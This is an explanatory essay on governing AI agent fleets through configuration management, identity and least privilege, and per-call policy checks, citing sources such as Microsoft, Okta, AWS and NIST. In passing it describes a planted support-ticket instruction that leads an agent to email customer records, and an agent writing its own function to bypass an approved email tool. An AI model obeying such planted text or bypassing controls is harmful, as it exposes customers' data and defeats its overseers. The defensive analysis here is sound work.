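The 5% figure is enough to work out what the repair interval does. Suppose that 5% of the machines still in their approved state leave it each day, at a constant rate, and that every repair succeeds. After t days without repair, the share still in the approved state is 0.95 to the power t. Averaged over a repair interval of T days, the share out of state is 1 − (1 − 0.95^T) / (0.0513 × T), where 0.0513 is the negative natural logarithm of 0.95. Applied to the 5,000 refund copies, the formula gives:

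| Time between repairs | Average share out of state | Copies out of state, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 49% | 2,450 |
| 7 days | 16% | 800 |
| 1 day | 2.5% | 126 |
| 1 hour | 0.11% | 5 |
| 5 minutes | 0.009% | 0.4 |

Copies in an unapproved state would make about 160,000 of the fleet's million daily tool calls if drift were repaired weekly, and about 90 if it were repaired every five minutes. For most purposes, checking hourly would be a large improvement on checking weekly, and it would use far fewer resources than checking every five minutes.

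The weakest assumption is that drift happens at a constant rate. Staff change many settings at once during an outage or a product launch and few on a quiet Sunday, so drift on the worst day can far exceed the average. The 5% figure describes one company's servers in 2012, and agents may drift faster or slower. The formula also covers only drift that the software can detect, which excludes most drift in agents' memory.

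### Drift that somebody wanted

Automatic repair can also do damage, because people often have good reasons for bypassing the approved process. In *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) report from interviews with a major cloud provider that engineers bypass the process to fix an outage quickly, to try out performance settings, and to turn on extra logging while they debug. In each case the live system drifts because nobody later copies the change into the written description. A tool that repaired such drift within five minutes could undo an emergency fix before the emergency was over.

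NSync, a research system, works in the opposite direction by updating the description to match the live system. It is an AI agent that works with Terraform, which creates cloud resources from written descriptions. NSync reads the cloud provider's log of requests and discards those that only read data or were canceled out by later requests. From the rest, it infers what the engineer meant to change, edits the Terraform files, and compares them with the live system without altering that system.

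The test used 372 changes to five public Terraform projects, which ranged from 47 resources to 1,930. An ordinary agent with file and shell tools produced a correct update on 49% of first attempts, and NSync did so on 80%. When one success in three attempts was enough, the figures were 71% and 97%. Both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, so a current model would probably do better. A company without an answer key can't tell which of three attempts is correct, so the first-attempt figure is closer to what it would experience than the 97% the researchers emphasize.

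NSync also treats every change it finds as one that should stay, and Yang and colleagues leave separating wanted from unwanted changes to future work. In the refund fleet, a system like this would write the $500 ceiling and the engineer's borrowed key into the approved record. It would be sensible to turn each detected difference into a proposed change with a deadline. If a responsible person approves it by then, the record changes. Otherwise, the software restores the old value.

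### When the check itself is wrong

If a monitoring tool fails and returns an empty list of changed prompts, the report looks just like one from a fleet with no drift. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that investigate cloud systems with tools that may silently return wrong data. In RIVA, one agent decides which property to verify and interprets the results, while another devises and runs the checks. They can reach a conclusion only after checking the property in two different ways, such as pinging a machine and sending it a message.

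The researchers used AIOpsLab, a benchmark that injects faults into cloud applications, and made one of the monitoring tools return empty text. A standard single agent then solved 27.3% of the tasks on average, and RIVA solved 50.0%. With every tool working, the single agent solved 28.0% and RIVA solved 43.8%. RIVA oddly scored higher with a broken tool, and the number of runs may have been small (7 successes in 16 would give 43.8%). When the researchers required three different checks, RIVA solved no tasks, because the benchmark didn't offer three ways to check the same property and RIVA kept searching until it ran out of steps.

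A system that fails half its tasks shouldn't decide whether a prompt has changed, especially when an ordinary program can compare two hashes with near certainty. A second, independent check is still worth copying. The retailer could read the refund ceiling from its settings and also attempt a $101 refund on a test account.

### Knight Capital: seven servers out of eight

In 2012, an incomplete update to a small fleet cost Knight Capital, a large US stock brokerage, more than $460 million. The SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, describes what happened.

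Knight was preparing its order router for a new program at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function.

Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required one to.

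When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter was no longer there to stop it. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Before the opening, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

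While trying to stop the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too, and the losses grew. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges.

The SEC concluded that a simple written double-check could have prevented the incident. An automatic comparison of all eight servers with the approved release would also have found the gap, provided it covered the router's code. The average share of machines outside the approved state is a poor measure of this kind of risk, since one server was enough to cause the loss.

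The failed rollback is a harder problem for configuration management. The old release had been safe only because no incoming order carried the flag. Traugott and Brown had warned a decade earlier that returning to old code is unsafe once a machine's data has changed. If the retailer returns its agents to last month's prompt, it needs to check that the order system, the refund tool and the stored conversations still work with that prompt.

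### Putting an agent's definition under version control

To apply the method to agents, an organization first writes each agent's definition as text and stores it in a version-control system, which records every change and who made it. The definition includes the prompt, the complete tool list, the permissions and the exact model version. A general model name such as "latest" isn't enough, because the supplier can point it at a different model.

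After someone approves the definition, software puts it into a standard form and computes a hash. Without the standard form, two files with the same settings in a different order would have different hashes. Whenever a copy starts, software outside the agent recomputes the hash and compares it with the approved one. Kaptein and colleagues propose this check at the start of each task. In their scheme, every change to a prompt or tool is a new registration, which creates a new hash and retires the old one.

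Other proposals differ mainly in when they check and what happens after a mismatch. *Recursive Governance* (2026) would compare prompts at every invocation and suspend an agent whose prompt doesn't match. *KYA* (2026) hashes 18 fields that affect policy, shows an operator which ones changed, and requests a review. Suspension is safer when a wrong action could do serious damage, but a review is probably enough for an agent that summarizes meetings.

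Checking a copy only at startup has the same weakness as a long repair interval. If the copy runs for a week without restarting, it goes a week without a check. Long-running copies therefore need checks during the session or a limit on session length.

Commercial services already provide part of this. Anthropic's *Define your agent* describes a versioned configuration that combines the model, prompt, tools, MCP servers and skills (reusable instructions for particular kinds of work). Microsoft's *Get agent version* describes an agent service in which every update creates a new version and leaves the old one unchanged.

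Nowicki (2026), in *Managed Agents tutorial*, demonstrates this on Anthropic's service with an agent that routes support tickets. Version 1 sent 19 of 20 test tickets to the right team. A product manager then added a rule that sent anything mentioning API usage to the platform team. Billing tickets often mention API usage too, so the share of them routed correctly fell from four in five to two in five. Directing new sessions back to version 1, which the service had kept, fixed the problem.

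The tutorial also shows that a new version can go live without approval. Any access key in the workspace can create one, and the service has no built-in approval step. An application that requests the agent by name alone gets the newest version in its next session. Nowicki's solution is to have live applications request a specific version number, which the company puts through its normal review. Anyone can then experiment with version 10 while customers still get version 1.

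### A deployment that checks the hash at each run

GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run AI agents on tasks in a code repository, include a hash check. A developer writes a text file with settings at the top and instructions for the agent below. A command compiles this into a lock file, which GitHub runs. The lock file's first line records a hash of the settings, according to GitHub's *Workflow Structure*. GitHub's *Frontmatter Hash Specification* (2026) says the hash is used to detect a lock file that no longer matches its source. By default, the software makes this comparison at the start of each run.

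Microsoft uses the system in the repository for SqlClient, a library that connects programs to SQL Server databases. The repository's *Agentic Workflow Edit Rules* require anyone who edits a workflow to recompile it in the same change. If someone forgets, an automatic check blocks the change, and a workflow with an outdated lock file fails when it runs. The rules cite an earlier change where this happened, but they give no figures on how often the check catches a mistake. The example also covers only one repository's workflows, which is a much smaller scale than a fleet of thousands of agents.

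The compiler also pins outside code to fixed versions. Workflows often use "actions", reusable steps that other people may maintain, and GitHub's *Releases and Versioning* explains that the lock file identifies each one by an exact commit. If an action's maintainer publishes new code, the workflow keeps using the old code until someone recompiles the workflow.

The original check, however, didn't cover the prompt. GitHub's *Compilation Process* says that the agent's instructions load at run time, so developers can edit them without recompiling. As a result, prompt edits "could silently drift" from the compiled file, according to GitHub's *Add body hash to lock metadata; support on.stale-check* (2026). That change, made in May 2026, added a second hash for the instructions and an optional setting that checks it at run time. Version control still records who edited a prompt, but a team that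 wants the run to stop after an unapproved edit has to turn on the full check. Before relying on any such product, an administrator should change one word of a prompt and see whether the agent still starts.

### What a matching hash leaves out

A hash covers only what the organization stores. *KYA* explicitly excludes drift in the supplier's model, in the environment where the tools run, and in the documents that an agent searches. For example, the refund agent's definition could stay the same while someone rewrites the returns policy it looks up.

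Tools that other people operate are a particular problem. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same test requests to tools on 16 MCP servers over several weeks. From day 22 onward, seven tools gave different results than they had at the start, although every server's recorded version was unchanged. A company that had approved those versions would have seen no difference in its records.

The retailer can avoid some of this by running its own copy of an MCP server from a fixed build. For a service that only the tracking company can operate, the retailer can store the approved tool descriptions, compare them with the current ones at each start, and repeat a few test requests on a schedule. That would probably have revealed the new tool for changing delivery addresses, but it would miss a change that the test requests don't trigger.

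### Memory and self-made tools

The most serious objection to configuration management for agents is that much of an agent's state develops after it starts. The refund copy with a saved note about loyalty-card members would pass all the hash checks above, because its prompt, model and tools match the record. Kaptein and colleagues describe a worse case, in which an agent that can run code bypasses the approved email tool by writing its own function to send email. They consider this an emerging risk, since most agents that companies now use can't run code freely.

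A fleet like this is convergent at best. The managed part matches the baseline while the unmanaged part grows every day. Burgess's method can't repair an agent's memory, because memory has no approved value to return to. Comparing copies of an agent doesn't help much either, since copies that served different customers should have different notes in memory.

The usual answer is to delete the instance and start a new one from the baseline. Traugott and Brown did this with damaged servers, and *Configuration Synchronization* recommends replacing servers frequently even when nothing seems wrong. Traugott and Brown took between ten minutes and two hours to rebuild a server, but a new agent session can start in seconds. Burgess's comparison with tearing down a building is therefore much less persuasive for agents. If the retailer rebuilds every copy each night, no copy has more than a day of unreviewed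 memory.

Rebuilding also erases anything useful the agent has learned. Yang and colleagues ran NSync with and without a file of notes from earlier repairs, which gives a rough idea of how much this loss can matter. The notes raised first-attempt accuracy from 76% to 80% overall. In one project it rose from 70% to 84%, but in another it fell from 70% to 65%. An assistant that has worked with the same client for months could lose much more from a rebuild.

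A company can keep some of the benefit by reviewing notes and adding the good ones to the baseline. NSync keeps its notes in a plain text file for each project and adds to it only after a successful repair. The retailer could store a similar file next to the prompt, let copies propose additions, and have a reviewer approve them before the next rebuild. Every copy would then get the useful lessons, and the reviewer would presumably reject the loyalty-card exception. But 5,000 copies could easily propose more notes than anyone has time to read, so the retailer would have to limit submissions.

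Backing up each copy's memory and restoring it after the rebuild would be a mistake, because an agent's saved notes go into the model's input along with its instructions. Restoring the notes would also restore the loyalty-card exception. Administrators do restore user data on a server, but a customer's spreadsheet doesn't normally change how the operating system works.

A rebuild also does not remove anything the agent stored elsewhere. A script in a shared folder, a comment on a customer's account or a newly created access key will still exist when the replacement starts, and the replacement may find and use it. To prevent this, the retailer has to restrict where each copy can write and which keys it can create.

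## The identity view: register every agent and limit what it can reach

Suppose the retailer finds a copy of its refund agent using an engineer's key. Configuration software can remove the key from that copy's settings, but the key still works. Any script that holds it, or anyone who finds it in a log file, can still open the full customer database. The database's log records all the agent's calls under the engineer's name, and the retailer can't cancel the key without locking the engineer out.

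Companies avoid this problem with employees by giving each one a separate account. A manager answers for the account, and the IT department closes it when the employee leaves. Companies could manage agents in much the same way by registering each agent, naming a person responsible for it, granting it least privilege (only the access its job requires), and removing it when the job ends.

These limits don't depend on the agent's client or prompt. A developer can escape managed settings by switching to another client, but the database will still refuse an account that lacks the right grant. The idea is also well tested. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of its identity specialists, the main mistakes companies now make with agents, such as sharing passwords and issuing permanent keys, have troubled identity systems for decades.

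### Registration and a credential

Registration creates a record of the agent and of the people who answer for it. Microsoft defines three roles for those people in Entra Agent ID, the part of its identity service built for agents. Owners handle setup and credentials, sponsors answer for the agent's purpose and decide when to retire it, and managers can request access for it. Every agent needs at least one sponsor. A sponsor can disable or delete an agent but can't turn it back on, according to EntraDiff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation. This seems sensible, because the person who first notices a misbehaving agent often works on the business side and should be able to stop it without waiting for an engineer.

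The agent then needs a way to prove its identity. The quickest option is an API key, a string that a service accepts as proof. NIST's specialists object that a key proves only that the caller has the key. A key also tends to give access to everything the service offers, and people leave keys in settings files and logs. One alternative is SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs, so nobody has to paste a secret into a file.

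The retailer must also decide whether its 5,000 copies share one identity. If they do, it can't cut off one bad copy without stopping the rest. Microsoft Entra creates agents from a blueprint and gives each one its own identity, credentials and permissions. According to the security company Semperis, administrators can still set a policy on the blueprint that applies to every agent made from it, or disable them all by disabling the blueprint.

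The blueprint therefore needs strong protection. An attacker who can add a credential to it can reach every agent identity made from it, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent Id* (2026). The retailer could reduce this risk by using separate blueprints for separate jobs and letting very few people edit them.

### Whose authority the agent uses

An agent with delegated authority acts for a particular user. Microsoft's *Choose an ecosystem partner for agent security and governance* gives the example of an agent that helps an employee organize an inbox. A delegated agent should get only the access that the user has and has agreed to share. If an employee can open 40 shared folders but grants the agent access only to a calendar, the agent should not be able to open the folders.

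Other agents act under their own authority. A refund copy that works through tickets at 3 a.m. can't use the permissions of an employee who is asleep, so the retailer grants permissions to the copy itself.

Delegation is risky when the user has too much access, since an agent that works for the finance director may be able to reach most of the company's accounts. If an agent has its own authority instead, people may use it to get around their limits. A warehouse worker who can't open the payroll system might ask a personnel agent to open it. To prevent this, the personnel agent's tools have to check the worker's rights as well as the agent's.

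### Tokens and conditions

An agent usually sends its main credential only to an identity provider, a service such as Entra or Okta that verifies accounts, and receives an access token to use with tools. The token is a signed message that identifies the agent, the service it may call, the actions it may take and when the token expires. A copy of a refund agent might get a token that lets it issue refunds in the payment system for one hour.

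Someone who steals that token from a log can use it for an hour at most, while the engineer's permanent key would work until somebody noticed the theft. Companies can also bind a token to a private key that stays with the agent, so that a thief needs both.

Token lifetime also affects how quickly a company can stop an agent. Many services check only the token's signature and expiry time, so a one-hour token issued just before the retailer disables a copy could keep working for almost an hour. At 200 calls a day, one copy makes about eight calls in that time, and the whole fleet could make up to 42,000. Five-minute tokens would cut the fleet's maximum to about 3,500 calls. But each copy makes a call only about once every seven minutes, so most calls would need a new token, and an outage at the identity provider would stop the fleet within minutes.

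The identity provider can also refuse to issue a token. Microsoft's Conditional Access, which blocks noncompliant laptops, now covers agents too. Microsoft provides ready-made policies for agents that act on a user's behalf, for agents that act alone, and for blocking agents that its software rates as high risk.

### Attestation, quarantine and revocation

An agent's access can become excessive within a year of launch, even if it was right at first. In periodic attestation, the person responsible for an agent confirms that it is still needed and that its permissions still fit its job. Staff at Microsoft (2026) told customers in May that organizations using Agent 365 still did these reviews manually, and that the company planned to automate more of the work.

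Some checks are easy to automate. Microsoft's *Agent 365* lists rules that expire inactive agents and flag those without an owner. An inactivity rule won't catch an agent that keeps producing a report nobody reads, so a person still has to check whether the work is useful. The retailer shouldn't ask anyone to repeat that check for 5,000 identical copies. One person could review the blueprint, while software lists any copies whose permissions differ from it.

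Attestation can also become a formality. NIST's specialists warn that people who receive too many approval requests start clicking "allow" by reflex. A sponsor who has to confirm 60 agents by Friday could easily do the same.

If an agent looks suspicious, the organization can quarantine it by disabling its identity while keeping its records for investigators. Revocation goes further and cancels the agent's credentials and permissions. The identity company Okta sells a kill switch that cuts off an agent's access to everything it reaches through Okta. Okta encourages customers to use the switch before confirming that anything is wrong. The switch doesn't affect systems the agent enters with a separate key.

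### When one agent calls another

Okta describes two common ways agents delegate work. In one, an employee asks an executive assistant agent to prepare a quarterly business review. That agent gives parts of the job to other agents, each limited to what the employee is allowed to see. In the other, a monitoring service detects a fault and starts a diagnostics agent, which calls a log-analysis agent. No user is involved, so the service's authority passes to each agent in turn.

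The usual safeguard is attenuation, which lets authority shrink at each handoff but never grow. The next agent can take an action only if the calling agent is permitted to take it and the organization allows the next agent to take it for this kind of request. The last agent in a chain therefore can't do anything that the first could not.

This rule is sometimes too strict. Suppose the refund agent can read only the current customer's orders, and it calls a fraud-checking agent that needs the customer's payment history. Under strict attenuation, the fraud agent can't read the history, because the refund agent can't. If the fraud agent uses its own access instead, the refund agent might obtain private data by querying it. A reasonable compromise is to let the fraud agent use its own access but return only "approve" or "refer to a person".

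Okta's Agent-to-Agent Connections, which was in early access in the first half of 2026, lets an administrator specify which agents and services may call a given agent, what each caller may request, and how long the permission lasts. Its tokens carry a record of who authorized each handoff, so an investigator can trace the final action back to its origin. Transaction Tokens, a specification that NIST's specialists mention, has a similar purpose.

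Okta's policies apply to the connection between two agents, while most of the Entra controls above apply to one agent or its blueprint. Even 50 agents have 2,450 possible connections, counting each direction separately, so it makes sense to block them all by default and approve the few the business needs.

Okta also offers a proxy between coding assistants and their MCP tools, for assistants that connect through stored keys. The assistant signs in through the company's identity provider, and the proxy logs every call. The company doesn't have to modify the assistant but must hire Okta's consultants to set up the proxy.

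### Agent 365 and Entra Agent ID in late 2026

Entra Agent ID provides the identities, and Agent 365 holds the registry where administrators can find an agent, block it or assign a new owner. In November, Microsoft (2026) reported that organizations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since its launch in May. That figure measures adoption, not how many of the agents have appropriate permissions.

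The basic parts are generally available, but many of the newer ones are still in preview:

| Capability | Latest announced status |
|---|---|
| Agent identities and blueprints in Entra | Generally available |
| Agent 365 for agents that act for a user, or work behind the scenes with their own access | Generally available since May |
| Rules for inactive and ownerless agents | Generally available since May |
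| Agent 365 for agents that take part in team workflows with their own access | Preview in May |
| Step-by-step tool for creating agent identities | Preview in mid-2026 |
| Entra identities for agents on other companies' platforms | Preview in November |
| A continuously updated risk rating for each agent | Preview in November |
| Management of agents across several of a company's Microsoft environments | Preview in November |
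| Temporary privileges for agents | Preview in November |

A company with agents on several platforms will probably care most about the identities for outside agents. The supported platforms include Salesforce, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft expected to finish the rollout in December. Once an administrator connects a platform, its agents appear in the registry without changes to their code. Microsoft cautions that capabilities vary by platform, so an administrator should check whether Entra can revoke a given agent's access or only list the agent.

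Temporary privileges could reduce risk considerably. Microsoft (2026) is extending to agents a system that already gives human administrators powerful roles only for the duration of a task. An agent that closes the accounts on the last day of each month could have write access to the ledger only on that day.

### How Microsoft governs its own agents

Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* describes how the company's IT department handles agents that employees build. The reviews become stricter as an agent gains tools and reaches more people:

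| Building tool | What the agent can do | Who can use it | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| SharePoint agent builder | Answer questions from SharePoint files | People with a link, or a Teams chat | None |
| Agent Builder in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Also use websites and preapproved data connections | The creator, or people with a link | None |
| Copilot Studio | Retrieve data or, in custom agents, change it in other systems | Up to 10 people, or the company through its agent catalog | For custom agents in the catalog: security, privacy, accessibility, responsible AI and the building environment |
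| Foundry, for professional developers | Call other systems directly | The company, through Teams or the catalog | The same reviews before publication |

Microsoft can skip the review for simple agents because they can only read and their access depends on what their creators can already open. This works only if the creators' access is appropriate. If someone has accidentally shared a salary file with the whole company, any employee's agent can find it. Microsoft therefore classifies its files by sensitivity, adds protections to those marked confidential or higher, and scans for misplaced passwords and other sensitive data.

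The reviews an agent needs also depend on location. An agent that answers employees' HR questions needed an additional review by European works councils, which represent staff, because it could access personal information.

Microsoft registers professionally built agents in the system it already uses to track internal apps, and expects each one to comply with policy within 14 days. If the refund fleet were live during that time, it would make 14 million calls.

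When employees leave, Microsoft deletes the agents they owned personally. Agents that belong to a team stay, but the team must keep attesting that it is accountable for them. This makes departures much easier to handle, although colleagues who relied on a departing employee's personal agent would lose it.

In Microsoft's experience, agents tend to fall out of compliance when the company introduces new policies, metrics or deadlines. This is the reverse of drift, because the rules change while the agent stays the same. A configuration tool that compares each agent with its old approved record would find nothing wrong. Before a rule change, the retailer could test the new rule against its registry, notify the owners of agents that would fail, and set a date for compliance. Microsoft tracks the number of compliant agents and how quickly teams fix violations, but the guide gives no results for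 either, so it's hard to tell how well the system works.

### When an agent's owner leaves

Suppose Elena, who manages supplier payments at the retailer, built an agent that checks invoices. She leaves on Friday, and nobody else wants the agent. It has used four routes into company and outside systems:

| System | How the agent gets in | What ends its access |
|---|---|---|
| Elena's mailbox | Delegated access from Elena | Disabling Elena's account and canceling its sessions |
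| Order database | The agent's own Entra identity | Disabling that identity and removing its database permissions |
| Logistics company's website | An API key saved in the agent's settings | Canceling the key on the logistics company's website |
| Copy of the supplier list | A script the agent wrote, which uses a separate database password | Deleting the script and changing the password |

Disabling Elena's account closes only the first route. Disabling the agent's identity closes the second after any existing tokens expire. The other two remain open because Entra doesn't control those credentials, and the script can keep running after the agent has gone.

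Someone also has to take responsibility for this work. Microsoft says its workflows for departing employees can notify the sponsor's manager and cosponsors and transfer the sponsorship to the manager. But its guidance is inconsistent about when a transfer happens. *Manage agent identities in your organization* describes an automatic transfer. Simform, a software company, concluded from the more detailed instructions that an administrator has to add the transfer task to a workflow, and that the departing employee's record must name a manager. Microsoft warns in *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* that without these workflows, agents transfer silently. Elena's manager could therefore become responsible for the agent without knowing that it exists. The retailer should test the transfer with a dummy employee before a real one leaves.

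The manager then disables the agent, and administrators close the other routes. They should delete the agent only after copying its list of permissions and searching the logs for systems that nobody remembered. Microsoft lets administrators restore a deleted agent identity within 30 days.

Some Entra agents also have user accounts, and Microsoft's guidance on removing these also conflicts. Microsoft says on one page that deleting a blueprint automatically removes its agents' user accounts, but on another that the accounts remain, unable to sign in, until someone deletes them manually. An administrator should therefore check for leftover accounts after deleting a blueprint.

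Finally, the retailer should try each old credential and confirm that the system rejects it. A closed registry entry isn't enough, because the logistics company's key was never registered.

### How much access an agent needs

Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent because the agent may do the same task differently each time. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict the actions an agent will require. They also ask how an agent should prove that it has authority for a specific action, and how to tie that authority to a human's approval.

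The paper proposes a project to show how companies can apply existing standards, including SPIFFE and OAuth (widely used for delegating access). It covers agents inside an organization and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later. NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In November, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity center (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as soliciting comments. The planned practice guide will include working examples, but for now companies have only NIST's questions and general advice.

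In a separate NIST consultation on agent security, respondents widely agreed that basic security practices still apply but need adapting (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*).

The evidence on how much unnecessary access agents hold is mostly qualitative. NIST's specialists say, without giving figures, that companies still grant overly broad roles. Okta cites a 2026 survey of senior technology leaders in which 90% of organizations had no way to govern what their live agents were doing, and about 54% had suffered a security incident because an agent acted unexpectedly. Those figures don't measure unused permissions, and they may help Okta sell its products.

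An organization can measure how many of its agents' permissions go unused by comparing those it granted with those the agents used. If a copy of a refund agent has 12 permissions and used nine of them in the past 90 days, a quarter went unused. Some of those may be needed for rare work, such as a product recall, so the owner should check before removing them. The percentage also counts all permissions equally, although one unused right to export the customer database is far more dangerous than ten unused rights to read the product catalog. It also doesn't show which of the used permissions are too broad, such as access to every customer's record when each ticket concerns only one.

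Unused access is probably riskier with agents than with employees. An employee may never notice an extra permission, but NIST's specialists warn that an agent looking for a way to complete its task may try unexpected tools, find forgotten credentials, or delete an entire dataset.

### Permissions that are harmless separately

Even perfect least privilege wouldn't stop the attack with the planted support ticket, because each step is allowed. The refund agent has to read customer records and send email, so it can email the records to a stranger, and the identity provider receives two valid requests. A reviewer who approves permissions one at a time will miss the risk of combining them. With 12 permissions there are 66 pairs to check, not counting longer combinations or the order of the steps.

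Narrower permissions can still limit the damage. For each ticket, the retailer could issue a token that opens only that customer's record, so a planted instruction couldn't expose the whole database. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that NIST's specialists recommend considering, lets software request access in this much detail. The email tool could also refuse to send to any address except the one on the customer's account. These limits would stop most leaks to strangers, but they would also block a legitimate request from a customer who has lost access to that address.

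Dividing work between two agents does not by itself prevent leaks of private data. If one agent reads records and passes free text to another that sends email, the text can include private data. The handoff needs a fixed format, such as an order number and one of six approved messages.

Some agents can't do their jobs under limits this tight. An agent that prepares reports for outside accountants has to read many records and send what it finds to people outside the company. A list of permissions can't determine whether one of its emails is acceptable, because that depends on what the agent has already read and what it put in the message.

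## The action-checking view: decide every tool call before it runs

Nobody can judge the report agent's emails to outside accountants when granting its permissions. Under the action-checking view, software outside the model examines each email when the agent proposes it and decides whether to allow it.

Tool calls can be checked before they run because the model can't carry out its own requests. The AWS post *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the model as untrusted because it can't reliably tell instructions from data. Planted text in a support ticket may lead the model to request a $5,000 refund, but the text has no effect on a separate program that compares the amount with a limit.

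The retailer could write these checks into each tool's code instead. AWS concedes that this is more robust than relying on a prompt, but rules scattered across dozens of tools are hard to review and change together. The retailer could also fix the order of the agent's steps in advance. This would remove much of the uncertainty, but it would also remove most of the reason for using an agent.

Cybersecurity agencies in the US and allied countries recommend evaluating policy at every call, not just at startup, according to *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026). People who build these systems mostly agree about where to put the check but disagree about what the rules need to express.

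### The path of one tool call

When a customer reports a broken lamp, a $90 refund goes through five stages:

1. The model produces a request to call the refund tool, with the order number and the amount. No money has moved yet.
2. A gateway between the agent and its tools holds the request. In some systems, the client does this instead.
3. The policy engine identifies the agent from its credentials and tests the request against every rule that applies.
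4. The engine permits the call, refuses it, or holds it until a person decides.
5. The engine logs the request, the decision and the version of the rules in force. The agent receives either the tool's result or a refusal.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an agent runtime built around this separation between what the model proposes and what the host program authorizes, but does not claim to formally guarantee safety.

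Kaptein and colleagues describe steering as an alternative to simply allowing or refusing a tool call. The engine pauses the task, either adds a hint to the model's input or asks a person, and then lets the agent continue. If a person approves, the approval becomes part of the task's history, so a later rule can require it.

The retailer can also test a new rule without enforcing it. AWS offers a log-only mode in which the engine records the calls it would have refused but lets them through. A week in this mode would show whether a rule meant to stop fraud would also block many ordinary refunds.

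### Scoring an action against everything before it

Kaptein and colleagues provide a general mathematical description of these checks. Each rule j is a function πj(A, P, s*, Σ) that returns a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the proposed action would violate the rule. The function has four inputs:

- A is the agent and its registered record, including its purpose, owner and risk class.
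- P is the path, meaning all the steps the agent has completed in this task.
- s* is the proposed action, with its arguments.
- Σ is the state shared across the fleet, such as which agents have read which kinds of data.

The same inputs must always produce the same score so that an investigator can reproduce a decision later. The engine can avoid rereading the whole path each time by keeping a few running values, such as the most sensitive data the agent has accessed and whether a person has approved anything.

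The shared state matters when no single agent breaks a rule. Suppose a bank must keep its advisers apart from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Both agents stay within their own permissions, and only a record covering both can show that information may have passed from the advisory side to the trading side.

The engine combines the rules' scores into one:

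v = 1 − Π(1 − πj)

If the rules are independent, this is the probability that the action violates at least one of them. Each task adds the score of its last step to a fleet-wide total. The organization tries to get as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping the expected total below a risk budget, B. If useful work weren't part of the goal, an engine could meet any budget by blocking every action.

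Ordinary access control is a special case of this function. It returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's allowed list and 1 if it isn't, and it ignores the path, the arguments and the shared state. A prompt isn't a case of the function, because it changes what the model is likely to propose without evaluating any proposal.

For example, a refund copy working on a complicated complaint might propose to email a courier as step 200 of a permitted 1,000. It has already read the customer's address, which the retailer labels as sensitivity 2 on a scale of 5. One rule scores any outgoing message by the most sensitive data the agent has read, giving 2/5, or 0.4. Another scores the length of the task, giving 200/1,000, or 0.2. The combined score is 1 − (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.52. If the retailer has set the engine to involve a person at 0.5, the email waits. If the copy had proposed an internal order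 lookup instead, the first rule would have returned 0 and the combined score would have been 0.2.

### What the 0.52 is worth

Nobody has measured whether emails like this one break policy 52% of the time. The 0.4 came from dividing one label by another, and if the retailer had labeled addresses 3 instead of 2, the same email would have scored 0.6. To test whether 0.4 is a real probability, the retailer would need to have people judge many past actions with that score and check whether about 40% were violations. Kaptein and colleagues call this the central open problem. In Kyvvu, the product they use as their example, the scores indicate only how serious a concern is.

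Uncalibrated scores make the risk budget almost meaningless. The paper gives an example budget of 0.1, meaning the organization tolerates an expected 0.1 violating tasks at any moment. If 5,000 copies each run one task, the average score can be at most 0.00002. A single task that ended with a score of 0.52 would use more than five times the whole budget, even if the agent had done nothing wrong.

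The assumption that violations are independent is also doubtful. With scores of 0.4 and 0.2, the true chance of at least one violation could be as low as 0.4, if the second violation occurs only with the first, or as high as 0.6, if they never occur together. That range is tolerable, but it widens quickly as rules are added. With 30 rules that each return 0.05, the formula gives 0.79, while the true figure could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1. If two departments write the same rule and both versions return 0.4, the formula gives 0.64, although the duplicate rule makes the action no riskier. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low scores can together block an action that no single rule would.

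Counting only the last step's score can miss an earlier violation. Suppose the courier email scores 0.52, a person approves it, and the copy then closes the ticket, which sends nothing outside the company. The first rule returns 0 for this last step and the second returns 0.201, so the task adds about 0.2 to the fleet's total and the email doesn't count. A rule could account for the email, since the path records it, but the paper's example rules don't.

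Applying the combining formula across all steps would overcorrect, because the length rule alone would push the score of any 200-step task to almost exactly 1. Recording the highest score among the steps that ran would be better, and here it would preserve the 0.52.

Most of these difficulties disappear if every rule returns yes or no, as Kaptein and colleagues expect the large majority of useful rules to do. The combined score is then 1 whenever any rule is violated, and nobody has to calibrate anything. For now, the framework is more useful as a list of what to consider when writing a rule than as a way to calculate risk.

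### Cedar and Amazon's gateway

Cedar is an open-source language that AWS developed for writing rules that permit or forbid actions. Each rule can include conditions on the details of the request. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that the engine permits a request only if at least one permission matches it and no prohibition does. A missing permission therefore blocks an action, and one department's permission can't cancel another's prohibition.

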